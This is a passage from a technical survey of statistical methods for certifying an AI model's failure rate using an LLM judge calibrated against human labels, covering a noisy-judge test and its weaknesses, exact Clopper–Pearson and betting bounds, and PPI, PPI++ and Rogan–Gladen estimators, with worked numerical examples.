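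FPR contributes more uncertainty than TPR, even though the evaluator knows FPR more precisely. The standard error is 0.011 for FPR and 0.067 for TPR. But when the failure rate is at the 10% limit, nine outputs in ten are passes, so an error in FPR counts nine times as much as an equal error in TPR. After weighting, FPR contributes 0.010 and TPR 0.007. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports a similar result for estimation. If an evaluator assumes slightly wrong values for the judge's rates, an error in FPR biases the estimated failure rate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in TPR, where θ is the true failure rate. At a failure rate of 5%, that is 19 times as much.

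More judge labels would barely help here. An unlimited number would raise the threshold only from 0.114 to 0.115, while another 380 human-labelled passes would raise it to 0.118. Balancing the calibration set can hurt. With 200 failures and 200 passes and the same estimated rates, the threshold would fall to 0.111, because some of the labels used to estimate TPR would have been more useful for estimating FPR.

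A judge does not always add much. In this example, the 400 human labels alone would have been enough to certify the model, since 20 failures is far below the 40 expected at the limit.

The TPR and FPR terms are easy to leave out by mistake, because the formula without them looks like an ordinary test of a proportion with p0 as the limit. Omitting them raises the threshold to 0.129. If the judge's true TPR is 0.90 and its true FPR is 0.05, a model exactly at the limit then has about a 33% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Collecting more judge labels pushes this chance toward 50%, because the threshold approaches the estimated p0 as n grows, and that estimate is too high in about half of all calibration sets.

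### Power and the oracle gap

Feng and colleagues prove two main results about the test's errors. Their Type I theorem states that the probability of certifying a model at or above the limit is at most

α + O(1/√n + 1/√m1 + 1/√m0),

where O(…) stands for a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor. Their Type II theorem gives the power, with a remainder of the same order:

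power ≈ Φ( [J·(τ − θ) − z·σ0] / σ1 ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The standard error σ0 is the square root in the threshold formula, calculated with the true TPR and FPR, and σ1 is the same but with p in place of p0. Power therefore grows with the judge's J and with the model's distance below the limit. Feng and colleagues also show that, with very many judge labels, a higher TPR raises power if TPR is above one half, and a higher FPR lowers power if FPR is below one half.

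They compare the test with an "oracle" test that knows TPR and FPR exactly, so only the p0(1 − p0)/n term remains. As n grows, the oracle's power approaches 1 for any model below the limit. The power of the real test levels off below 1, because the uncertainty from the calibration set does not shrink. In the 400-label example, keeping the calibration set at 20 failures and 380 passes, the power is roughly:

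| True failure rate | Estimated TPR and FPR | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 7.5% | 52% | Almost 100% |
| 9% | 17% | 81% |

For the model with a 9% failure rate, unlimited judge labels would raise the oracle test's power to 100% but leave the real test's power at about 17%.

Part of this gap arises because the test uses the human labels only to estimate TPR and FPR. It doesn't use the share of the 400 outputs that were failures (20, or 5%), which PPI uses directly. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a strictly smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to which the noisy test is equivalent.

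The rest of the gap comes from not knowing the judge's error rates, and a better formula can't remove it. Shen and colleagues give large-sample variances with and without known judge rates, so the two parts of the gap can be compared. In the example, for a model with a 5% failure rate, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1.35 percentage points with the Rogan–Gladen estimator and 0.85 with PPI++, the version of PPI that also tunes the weight given to the judge. It would be 0.33 if the judge's error rates were known.

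Outside knowledge about the judge can narrow the gap. Feng and colleagues set ranges for TPR and FPR in advance and moved any estimate outside its range to the nearest end. The loose ranges required only that TPR be at least 0.5 and FPR at most 0.5. The tight ranges let estimates deviate from the true value by up to 1%, 2.5% or 5%. Restricting the estimates this way lowered the Type II error rate, mostly when the calibration set had fewer than 50 labels.

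The tight ranges are unrealistic because the experimenters built them around the true values. To estimate an FPR of 0.05 to within 5% of its value, an evaluator would need about 29,000 human-labelled passes. Feng and colleagues also warn that a range that excludes the true value can push the Type I error rate above α.

Shen and colleagues take the ranges from the calibration set itself, so they need no outside knowledge. They estimate θ, TPR and FPR together by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable. They restrict TPR and FPR to 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain each rate with 75% probability given the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and applying the method within each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The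 method improves estimation but adds a small bias, and Shen and colleagues' theory does not cover ranges taken from the same labels as the estimates. It therefore cannot yet replace a test that has to limit how often it wrongly certifies a model.

### Experiments

Feng and colleagues compared six tests at a 5% significance level: the noisy test, its oracle version, a test on the human labels alone, and tests based on PPI and two of its variants, PPI++ and Ridge PPI (which shrinks the judge's weight for stability). They redrew the data 1,000 times for each setting.

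The synthetic experiments generated true labels at a chosen failure rate between 1% and 50%, then flipped some at random to imitate a judge with given true and false positive rates. The limit on the failure rate was 25%, and the experiments used 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The other experiments used real models and data.

| Data | Model under test | What counts as a failure | Judges |
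|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | Qwen2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, used as toxicity classifiers | A wrong toxicity label | LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B |
| Hate Speech Offensive (tweets) | The same two models, used as hate-speech classifiers | A wrong hate-speech label | The same four |
| SafeRLHF (answers to prompts) | Alpaca-7B | An unsafe answer | The same four |

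On the real data, each model's failure rate was fixed, so the experimenters varied the limit from 1% to 99%.

They report that every method kept the Type I error rate at about 5% or below. The noisy test had more power than the human-only test when the judge was good, and less when it was poor. In another synthetic experiment, they fixed TPR at 0.95 and raised FPR in steps from 0.05 to at least 0.70. The Type I error rate stayed below 5% throughout, but by the time FPR reached 0.50, the noisy test was at best equal to the human-only test. A valid test should certify fewer models, including good ones, when the judge is bad.

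The PPI-based tests usually had more power than the noisy test, especially with poor judges, but never more than the oracle. When the judge's true positive rate was high and its false positive rate was low, some PPI variants were no longer more powerful than the noisy test.

On Jigsaw, the judge flagged a failure only if it found one with each of two prompts. Feng and colleagues report a higher TPR and a lower FPR for this rule than for single prompts. Requiring both prompts to agree should lower the FPR, but it can't catch more failures than either prompt catches alone, so the single-prompt runs probably differed in some other way.

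These results are good evidence that the variance terms work when failures are common. They are weaker evidence for safety certification, where failures are rare. In the synthetic runs, a calibration set for a model at the limit contains about 25 failures. On the tweets, one classifier was wrong 41% of the time. Wrong certificates are most likely when the limit is just below the true failure rate, so the important limits for this classifier were near 40%. The experiments could also easily miss a true error rate of 6%, though they would reveal one of 8%, because with 1,000 trials a measured rate near 5% has a margin of about 1.4 points.

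### The case for modelling the judge

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy test has somewhat less power than PPI, but they prefer it because it shows which kinds of errors the judge makes. PPI corrects the judge's average error without separating missed failures from false alarms, while the noisy test uses the judge's TPR and FPR. With the noisy test, an evaluator can see which kind of error is reducing power, predict whether a different judge would help, and decide which kind of output people should label next.

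This is a good argument for estimating TPR and FPR, but a weaker one for basing the decision on them. The calibration set provides both rates whichever test the evaluator runs, so the evaluator can report them beside a PPI-based test and keep that test's extra power. The noisy test has a clearer advantage when the calibration set contains a deliberately chosen mix of failures and passes, because this biases PPI, as described earlier, but not the estimates of TPR and FPR.

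### Whether the guarantee is finite-sample

Feng and colleagues prove that the Type-I error rate is at most α plus a remainder, which is weaker than the "finite-sample Type-I error control" claimed in their abstract. They do not state the constant that determines the remainder's size, so an evaluator cannot calculate the bound for any actual sample. If the constant were 0.5, the remainder for the 20 failures in the example would add 0.5/√20, or about 11 percentage points, to the intended 5%.

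The remainder comes from approximating the exact distribution of the labels with a normal curve. The proof bounds the error of this approximation with the Berry–Esseen theorem, though its last step also contains an approximate equality. The guarantee is asymptotic, with a known rate of convergence. Feng and colleagues list the normal approximation as a limitation because it may lose precision when there are fewer than five calibration labels or when failures are rare. They suggest exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds for such cases.

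This problem can occur with well over five labels. Consider a judge with a true TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.01, a model exactly at the 10% limit, and a calibration set of 10 failures and 90 passes. The judge catches all ten failures in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of such sets. The estimated TPR is then 1, so the TPR variance term, which contains 1 − TPR, becomes zero, and the formula treats a rate estimated from only ten outputs as exact.

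With no false alarms, the threshold is 0.095, above the true judged rate of 0.089, so the model nearly always passes. Over all calibration sets of this kind, with 10,000 judge labels, the Type I error rate is about 11%. For calibration sets with 5 failures and 45 passes, it is about 25%. Feng and colleagues write that the test "automatically becomes more conservative when calibration data is scarce", but here it becomes less conservative.

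Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each calibration rate to avoid zero variances in their confidence interval. The same adjustment would lower the threshold in this example from 0.095 to 0.080, and the model would almost certainly fail. The adjustment is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that the error rate stays below 5% in every case.

A separate problem is that the 5% guarantee averages over the judge's labels on the calibration set, so it does not apply to the particular set an evaluator has in hand. Feng and colleagues state the theorem "conditioned on" the human-labelled set, but in their notation that set contains the outputs and the human labels, not the judge's labels. The proof treats the number of failures caught as a binomial draw with probability TPR.

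Even this requires a loose reading of the condition. If the output texts are fixed and the judge always gives the same answer to the same text, the estimated TPR has no randomness left. The proof can instead hold fixed the numbers of failures and passes. The guarantee is then an average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn with those numbers. An appendix to the paper likewise describes the error control as holding "in expectation" over both datasets.

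The difference matters because the actual risk depends heavily on which sample is drawn. The table below uses the 400-label example again, with a model exactly at the 10% limit and a judge whose true rates are 0.90 for catching failures and 0.05 for false alarms. In each case the judge catches 18 of 20 failures, and only the number of false alarms changes.

| False alarms among 380 passes | Threshold | Chance of wrongly certifying the model |
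|---|---|---|
| 19 (the expected number) | 0.114 | Almost 0 |
| 25 | 0.127 | 1% |
| 29 | 0.135 | 49% |
| 32 | 0.141 | 97% |

The chance of a wrong certificate, averaged over all possible draws, is about 5%, as intended. But an evaluator with 32 false alarms has almost no protection against a wrong certificate, and the test result doesn't show this.

In one case from Feng and colleagues' data, a classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets, so it should have failed a test with a 30% limit. In a calibration set of 25 tweets, the judge caught all eight errors but raised false alarms on nine of the 17 correct labels, for an estimated FPR of 0.529. This put p0 at 0.670. The judge's rate on the larger set was 0.447, well below p0, so the noisy test wrongly certified the classifier, while the human-only test on the same 25 tweets did not.

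Calculating the corrected failure rate would have caught this mistake, because the result is −17%. The judged failure rate must lie between the judge's FPR and TPR, so an FPR of 0.529 is incompatible with a judged rate of 0.447 unless the judge is worse than chance. Evaluators should calculate the corrected rate before accepting a certificate, and treat a clearly negative value as a sign that the calibration set is unrepresentative or too small.

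Human-only tests can also give the wrong result when the sample is unlucky. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, people found only three errors among 25 tweets, and the human-only test certified the same classifier while the noisy test did not. A human-only test needs new labels for every model, so one unlucky sample affects only one decision, but an unlucky calibration set for a judge could affect many because developers may well reuse it across models.

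Suppose a developer calibrates a judge once, as in the 400-label example, and then uses it to test 50 models whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit. With a 5% error rate, two or three models would wrongly pass on average. Few or none will pass with most calibration sets, but with roughly one set in twenty, most of the 50 will. Using a new calibration set for each release decision would prevent these errors from occurring together, but would require more human labels.

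## Exact bounds for small samples and rare failures

The judge-based test of Feng and colleagues sets its threshold with a normal curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, because the average of many independent labels is approximately normal. With yes/no labels, the sample must contain enough of both failures and passes, so thousands of outputs can be too few if almost none are failures. Exact methods avoid this problem by using the binomial distribution directly, but their bounds are wider.

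### How the normal approximation fails

The textbook 95% interval for a failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96·√(rate·(1 − rate)/n). If a model fails 2% of the time and people label 50 outputs, 36% of such samples contain no failures. The observed rate and estimated variance are then both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

Even when the sample contains some failures, the distribution of the count is skewed, unlike a normal curve, because the count cannot fall below zero but can land well above its average. More outputs do not help if failures also become rarer. With 100 outputs and a true failure rate of 2%, the interval contains the true rate 87% of the time instead of 95%. With 3,000 outputs and a rate of 0.1%, that drops to 80%. In nearly all the misses, the sample has at most one failure and the whole interval lies below the true rate, which makes the model look safer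 than it is.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the problem for ordinary benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 data sets of each size for each accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, normal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. This average probably understates the risk for safety work, because most of the simulated accuracies were far from 0 and 1. On real benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions, they also found intervals that had zero width or extended above 100%.

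Arawjo tested rarer outcomes by simulating 2,000 samples at each sample size for each of 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%.

| Interval | Average coverage | Worst-case coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.183 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

The normal interval's average coverage was 69% with 15 items and 91% with 100. The bootstrap, which redraws the observed sample many times to see how much the estimate varies, did no better. Redrawing a sample that contains no failures never produces a failure. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and the accompanying software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

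### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound comes from asking which failure rates are compatible with the observed count. If people find x failures in n outputs, the 95% upper bound U is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time:

P(x or fewer failures in n outputs, if the rate is U) = α.

Software computes U as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. A lower bound works the same way, using the probability of x or more failures. A two-sided interval uses α/2 in place of α for each bound.

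The earlier rule of certifying a model at four or fewer failures in 100 is equivalent to checking that this upper bound is below the 10% limit. Four failures give a bound of 8.9%, and five give 10.2%.

With no failures, the formula has a simple solution. A model with failure rate U produces n passes in a row with probability (1 − U)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in 100 outputs therefore puts the failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The same formula gives the smallest sample that can certify a model at each limit.

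| Limit on the failure rate | Outputs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum sizes, and they give little power. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 outputs without a failure.

Both Arawjo and Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval over Clopper–Pearson for yes/no data, because Clopper–Pearson is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the variance at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, so it does not shrink to zero width when the observed rate is 0. Wilson is a good choice for reporting a model's accuracy, but a certificate needs its error rate to stay below α in the worst case, and only Clopper–Pearson kept 95% coverage everywhere in Arawjo's simulations. With no failures in 100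 outputs, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 2.6%, but a model that fails just over 2.6% of the time has about a 7% chance of producing that result.

The difference between the normal and exact bounds shrinks as failures accumulate. With 20 failures in 400 outputs, the normal upper bound is 6.8% and the exact one is 7.2%. With 200 failures in 4,000 outputs, both are about 5.6%.

### An exact bound that uses the judge

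The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to a single rate, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate depends on three:

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

To find the largest failure rate compatible with the data, the evaluator needs to know whether θ rises or falls as each rate increases. Differentiating θ with respect to each rate gives the following slopes.

| Rate | Slope of θ | Effect of raising the rate |
|---|---|---|
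| Judge's rate, p | 1/J | θ rises |
| FPR | (p − TPR)/J² | θ falls if p is below TPR |
| TPR | −(p − FPR)/J² | θ falls if p is above FPR |

The conditions in the last column hold for any judge that is better than chance, because its rate p lies between FPR and TPR. The highest plausible θ therefore combines a high p with a low FPR and a low TPR. If FPR is low, more of the judge's flags are real failures, and if TPR is low, the judge missed more failures.

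The evaluator calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on p and lower bounds on FPR and TPR, each with an error probability of α/3, and puts them into the formula. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, which is α. If all three are right, the resulting upper bound on the failure rate is also right. If the upper bound on p reaches the lower bound on TPR, the data cannot rule out any failure rate, and the evaluator has to report a bound of 100%.

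This guarantee holds at any sample size, but it rests on assumptions about the data:

- The outputs are independent draws from the model's intended use. If 400 outputs are answers to four questions about each of 100 passages, and the model tends to get all four right or all four wrong, they carry little more information than 100 outputs. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of such grouped questions, Clopper–Pearson intervals failed too.
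- The judge is stable, meaning that its TPR and FPR are the same on the calibration set and the judge-only set.
- The judge is better than chance.

The combined bound avoids wrongly certifying the model in the earlier example, where the judge caught all ten failures in a small calibration set and raised no false alarms on the 90 passes. Catching ten failures out of ten gives an exact lower bound of 0.66 on TPR. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%, which is too high to certify the model.

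### The 400-label example again

In the earlier example, the judge caught 18 of 20 failures, raised 19 false alarms on 380 passes, and flagged 925 of 10,000 further outputs. Splitting an α of 5% equally among the three rates gives each bound an error probability of 1.67%. The last column shows the corrected failure rate when one rate is set to its bound and the other two stay at their estimates.

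| Rate | Estimate | Exact bound | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.0925 | 0.0989 (upper) | 5.8% |
| FPR | 0.0500 | 0.0290 (lower) | 7.3% |
| TPR | 0.9000 | 0.6642 (lower) | 6.9% |
| All three | | | 11.0% |

The combined bound is (0.0989 − 0.0290) / (0.6642 − 0.0290), or 11.0%, so the evaluator cannot certify the model at a 10% limit. The human labels alone give an exact bound of 7.2%, which is low enough to certify it, so adding 10,000 judge labels made the bound worse.

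One reason is that the combined bound assumes the estimates of all three rates are off in the unfavorable direction at once. Independent errors rarely all go the same way, and a normal approximation accounts for this by adding variances. For the same three rates, it gives a bound of about 7.2%. Another reason is that the combined bound, like the noisy test, ignores the share of failures among the 400 human labels. The human-only bound depends entirely on that share.

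As with the noisy test, more judge labels would barely lower the bound. Even if the evaluator knew that p was exactly 0.0925, the bound would still be about 10.0%. Dividing α unevenly, with less for p and more for the other two, lowers the bound by less than 0.2 percentage points.

With a random calibration set of this size, the evaluator should therefore choose the human-only bound before seeing the results. Calculating both bounds and reporting the lower one would raise the error rate above α. The combined bound is useful when people labelled a set balanced by true label, or labelled an earlier model's outputs and the judge behaves the same way on both models' outputs, because neither set gives a human-only bound for the new model.

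### Less wasteful ways to combine the rates

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem for imperfect disease tests. The method first calculates a 99.9% interval for each of the three rates, which uses 0.3 percentage points of the 5% error budget. For each candidate prevalence, it then simulates the test statistic under many combinations of rates inside those intervals. It rejects the candidate only if every combination gives a p-value below the remaining 4.7%. The statistic adds variances in the usual way, so the method does not assume that all three rates take their worst values at once.

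In simulated surveys of 3,330 people, the true prevalence was 1.2% and the test caught 83% of cases. With 371 known negatives to measure the false positive rate, normal-approximation intervals covered the true prevalence as little as 89% of the time, while the exact method's coverage stayed between 95% and 99%. With 3,324 known negatives, the normal-approximation intervals had coverage close to 95%. The exact method's coverage dropped to 93.2% in one of those settings, possibly because it calculates its p-values by simulation on a finite grid.

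In an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, in April 2020, 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. When the test's false positive rate was estimated from 371 known negatives, three of which had tested positive, the exact 95% interval for prevalence ran from 0% to 2.1%, so every positive result could have been false. With 3,324 known negatives, the interval ran from 0.7% to 1.9%. Safety evaluators have the same problem when failures are rare and they have few human-labelled passes.

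*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) uses a faster method called melding, which combines the beta distributions behind the Clopper–Pearson bounds instead of the bounds themselves. In the 400-label example, an evaluator would draw p, FPR and TPR many times from these distributions, calculate the corrected failure rate for each draw, and take the 95th percentile. The result is about 7.7%, far below 11.0% and low enough to certify the model. However, the simple union-bound proof behind the 11.0% figure does not apply to melding.

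### Bounds for judge-corrected values

Clopper–Pearson requires yes/no data, but some evaluations produce scores between 0 and 1, and some corrections turn each human label into a number other than 0 or 1. Other bounds handle such values and require only independent draws and a known range.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest one. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) states it for averages of model responses. In one-sided form, with probability at least 1 − α the true mean is below

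average + R·√(ln(1/α) / (2n)),

where R is the width of the range. The formula contains no variance, so it allows for the most spread-out data possible. This is very wasteful for rare failures, whose variance is small.

An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V instead. A common version is

average + √(2V·ln(2/α)/n) + 7R·ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

The last term is needed because the true variance is unknown. It shrinks faster than the others as n grows, but it can dominate in small samples.

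Betting bounds are usually tighter. To test a candidate failure rate b, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ·(b − v) after each value v. The evaluator fixes the bet λ in advance, keeping it small enough that the stake can never go negative. Values below b make the stake grow. If the true rate is b or higher, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the chance of finishing with 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rejects every b for which the stake reaches 20, and the smallest rejected b is the 95% upper bound. The bet can also change from value to value if it depends only on earlier values, and one version of the method lets the evaluator stop early.

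Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed this approach in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), where it gave narrower intervals than the alternatives on skewed data with a small variance. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting, which helps explain why a well-chosen bet can improve on them.

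These bounds can include the judge without estimating TPR or FPR. In the 400-label example, the evaluator can match each human-labelled output with 25 of the 10,000 judge-only outputs and calculate

v = human label − ½·(judge's label) + ½·(average judge label on the 25 others).

If the human-labelled outputs are a random sample, the two judge terms cancel on average, so the mean of v is the true failure rate however inaccurate the judge is. A good judge lowers the variance of v. The factor of ½ must be chosen before anyone sees these labels. The average of v is again 5%, and the 95% upper bounds are as follows.

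| Method | Human labels only | Judge-corrected values |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7.2% | Does not apply |
| Betting, fixed bet | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Hoeffding | 11.1% | 17.2% |

The correction lowers the variance by about 40% but doubles the range, because v can lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The Hoeffding bound depends only on the range, so it becomes much looser. The empirical Bernstein bound gains from the lower variance but loses more through its last term. Only betting benefits from the judge here, and it just matches what Clopper–Pearson achieves without a judge.

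The betting figures also depend on well-chosen bets. They use 0.42 for the human labels and 0.6 for the corrected values, which suit a model that fails about 5% of the time. Halving the bet on the corrected values to 0.3 raises the bound from 7.2% to 8.0%.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026) apply the same idea in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, but use predictions based on earlier models' results instead of a judge. Their bounds are valid even if the predictions are poor, though they then shrink more slowly. Hsu and Shekhar also choose which questions to ask, and found that rarely asked questions force the bets to be small because a single answer can change the estimate a lot. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules.

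For scores that are not yes/no, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) recommends no single bound but shows that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is never worse than Hoeffding. This bound uses the smaller of two p-values, one from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and one from a binomial tail probability multiplied by e (about 2.72). On the 400 human labels it gives 7.8%, which is slightly better than the fixed bet, and it requires no tuning.

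## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A bound can be enough to decide whether to certify a model, but most evaluations report a score, such as the share of the model's answers that are correct. The share that the judge marks correct is a biased estimate of this score, while an estimate from human labels alone is unbiased but imprecise. Estimators that combine the two differ mainly in how much the judge's labels can change the human-only estimate.

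### One dataset, five estimates

Suppose a label of 1 now means correct, and people label a random sample of 200 answers and find 120 correct. The judge marks 108 of those 120 as correct, along with 24 of the 80 wrong answers, so its estimated TPR is 0.90, its FPR is 0.30 and J is 0.60. The judge then labels 10,000 more answers from the same model and marks 6,300 as correct.

| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated share correct |
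|---|---|---|
| Raw judge's rate | 6,300 / 10,000 | 63.0% |
| Human-only rate | 120 / 200 | 60.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.63 − 0.30) / 0.60 | 55.0% |
| PPI | 0.63 − (0.66 − 0.60) | 57.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.60 + 0.629 × (0.63 − 0.66) | 58.1% |

PPI subtracts the judge's average error from the raw score. On the calibration set, the judge marks 132 of the 200 answers (66%) as correct, six points more than people do, so PPI lowers the raw score from 63% to 57%. PPI++ starts from the human rate of 60% and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the raw score and the judge's rate on the calibration set. Here λ is 0.629 and the difference is −3 points, which gives 58.1%.

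All the estimators except the raw rate can be written this way. If h is the human rate on the calibration set and p_cal is the judge's rate there, then

estimate = h + λ·(p − p_cal).

The estimate is the human-only rate when λ = 0, the PPI estimate when λ = 1 and the Rogan–Gladen estimate when λ = 1/J. The last case holds because the calibration counts satisfy p_cal = FPR + J·h exactly (0.66 = 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.60), so (p − FPR)/J equals h + (p − p_cal)/J.

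These estimators agree when the judge's rate is the same on both sets. In the earlier 400-label example, they all give 5%. When the rates differ, Rogan–Gladen treats the whole gap as a difference in true rates. A true difference is multiplied by J in the judge's labels, so the method divides the 3-point gap by J to get 5 points. PPI++ makes a smaller adjustment, because the judge may by chance have wrongly approved more answers than usual in the calibration set.

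### Variance and the best weight

For a random calibration set and a fixed λ, the variance formula of Chen and colleagues can be written as

θ(1 − θ)/m − 2λ·J·θ(1 − θ)/m + λ²·p(1 − p)·(1/m + 1/n).

The first term is the variance of the human-only rate. The second is the reduction in variance from using the judge. If the calibration set happens to contain too many correct answers, the judge's rate there also tends to be high, and the correction removes part of the excess. The third is the noise that the judge's labels add. The table uses the calibration set's rates, θ = 0.60 and p = 0.66.

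| Estimator | λ | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0 | 3.5 | 53.2% to 66.8% |
| PPI++ | 0.629 | 2.7 | 52.8% to 63.5% |
| PPI | 1 | 3.0 | 51.1% to 62.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.667 | 4.4 | 46.3% to 63.7% |

The raw judge's rate has a much smaller standard error, 0.5 points, but its interval is centred on p instead of θ.

As λ varies, the variance follows a parabola whose lowest point is at

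λ* = [J·θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))] · n/(n + m).

PPI++ uses an estimate of λ*. At λ* itself, the variance is the human-only variance times 1 − ρ²·n/(n + m), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Here ρ is 0.62, so the variance falls by 38%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses nearly the same factor to work out how many human labels a judge saves. The next section covers that calculation.

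PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen because its weight is closer to λ*, the lowest point of the parabola. λ* is at most 1 and Rogan–Gladen's weight 1/J is at least 1, so PPI's weight of exactly 1 is always at least as close to λ*.

The difference is largest for weak judges. The next table covers judges whose TPR equals 1 − FPR, with the same 200 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and true rate of 60%.

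| J | Human-only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

(Standard errors in percentage points.)

Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which magnifies the sampling errors in p and FPR. Its variance grows as 1/J², so halving J from 0.4 to 0.2 roughly doubles its standard error. PPI++ reduces λ*, its weight on the judge, as J shrinks. With a useless judge, λ* is 0 and the estimate is just the human rate. Plain PPI keeps this weight at 1, so a weak judge makes it less precise than the human labels alone.

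With a poor enough judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction can add more error than it removes. At J = 0.2, the judge's raw rate is 52%, which is 8 points too low, but the corrected rate has a standard error of 17.5 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured J for two judges grading two models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The estimates ranged from 0.67 in mathematics to 0.09 in biology. The 95% interval for the biology estimate ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the Rogan–Gladen correction could have meant dividing by almost zero or by a number with the wrong sign. The paper recommends checking J before correcting anything and, when J is low, treating all estimates with more caution, including those from PPI++.

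With the ideal λ, PPI++ never does worse than using the human labels alone, but the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels, and the usual interval treats that estimate as exact. According to Arawjo, this fails when the labelled sample is small. Arawjo's version keeps λ between 0 and 1, shrinks it using 800 resamples of the labelled pairs, and adds the variance of λ to that of the score. This kept the Type I error rate near its intended level without losing the benefit of a strong judge. Fixing λ before seeing the labels is a simpler precaution and leaves the score estimate exactly unbiased at any sample size.

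### The efficient estimator

Chen and colleagues also ask how small the variance can be. Their answer depends on E[true label | judge label], the average true label among outputs with a given judge label. In the example, 108 of the 132 answers the judge approved were correct, so this average is 0.818 for a judge label of 1. It is 12/68, or 0.176, for a judge label of 0. Replacing each of the 10,200 judge labels with the matching average and taking the mean gives 58.1%, the same estimate as PPI++.

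The theory behind this estimator uses influence functions, which describe how much each observation moves an estimate in a large sample. The efficient influence function is the one with the smallest variance among those available without further assumptions. If μ stands for E[true label | judge label], it is

μ − θ + [(n + m)/m]·(true label − μ),

where the second part applies only to outputs with human labels. Each output contributes the value predicted from its judge label. Each human-labelled output also contributes its prediction error, which counts 51 times in the example because 200 human labels represent 10,200 outputs.

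PPI is less efficient because it uses the judge's labels of 1 and 0 where the efficient estimator uses the averages 0.818 and 0.176. PPI++ allows any straight line from labels to averages, and because there are only two labels, a line can always pass through both averages. The slope here is 0.818 − 0.176 = 0.642, and multiplying it by n/(n + m) gives the λ of 0.629. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes/no labels, PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood all have the same large-sample variance.

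With rating scales, a straight line may be a poor fit for the relationship between the judge's ratings and the true scores. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with three ratings and raised the true average score behind the top rating from 3 to 9. All the corrected methods kept roughly the right coverage. Calculating a separate average for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++, and PPI gave the widest. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which low and high true values get the same prediction. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ sets λ to 0 and gains nothing from the predictions. Using only the predictions for one half of the inputs lowers the variance by up to 16%.

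Flexible methods can overfit a small calibration set. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated fitting a prediction rule to the human labels and then using the same labels to correct it. When 10% of the data had human labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Cross-fitting, which fits the rule on one part of the labels and corrects it on another, brought coverage close to 95% once 20% of the data had labels.

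### How the estimators compare in practice

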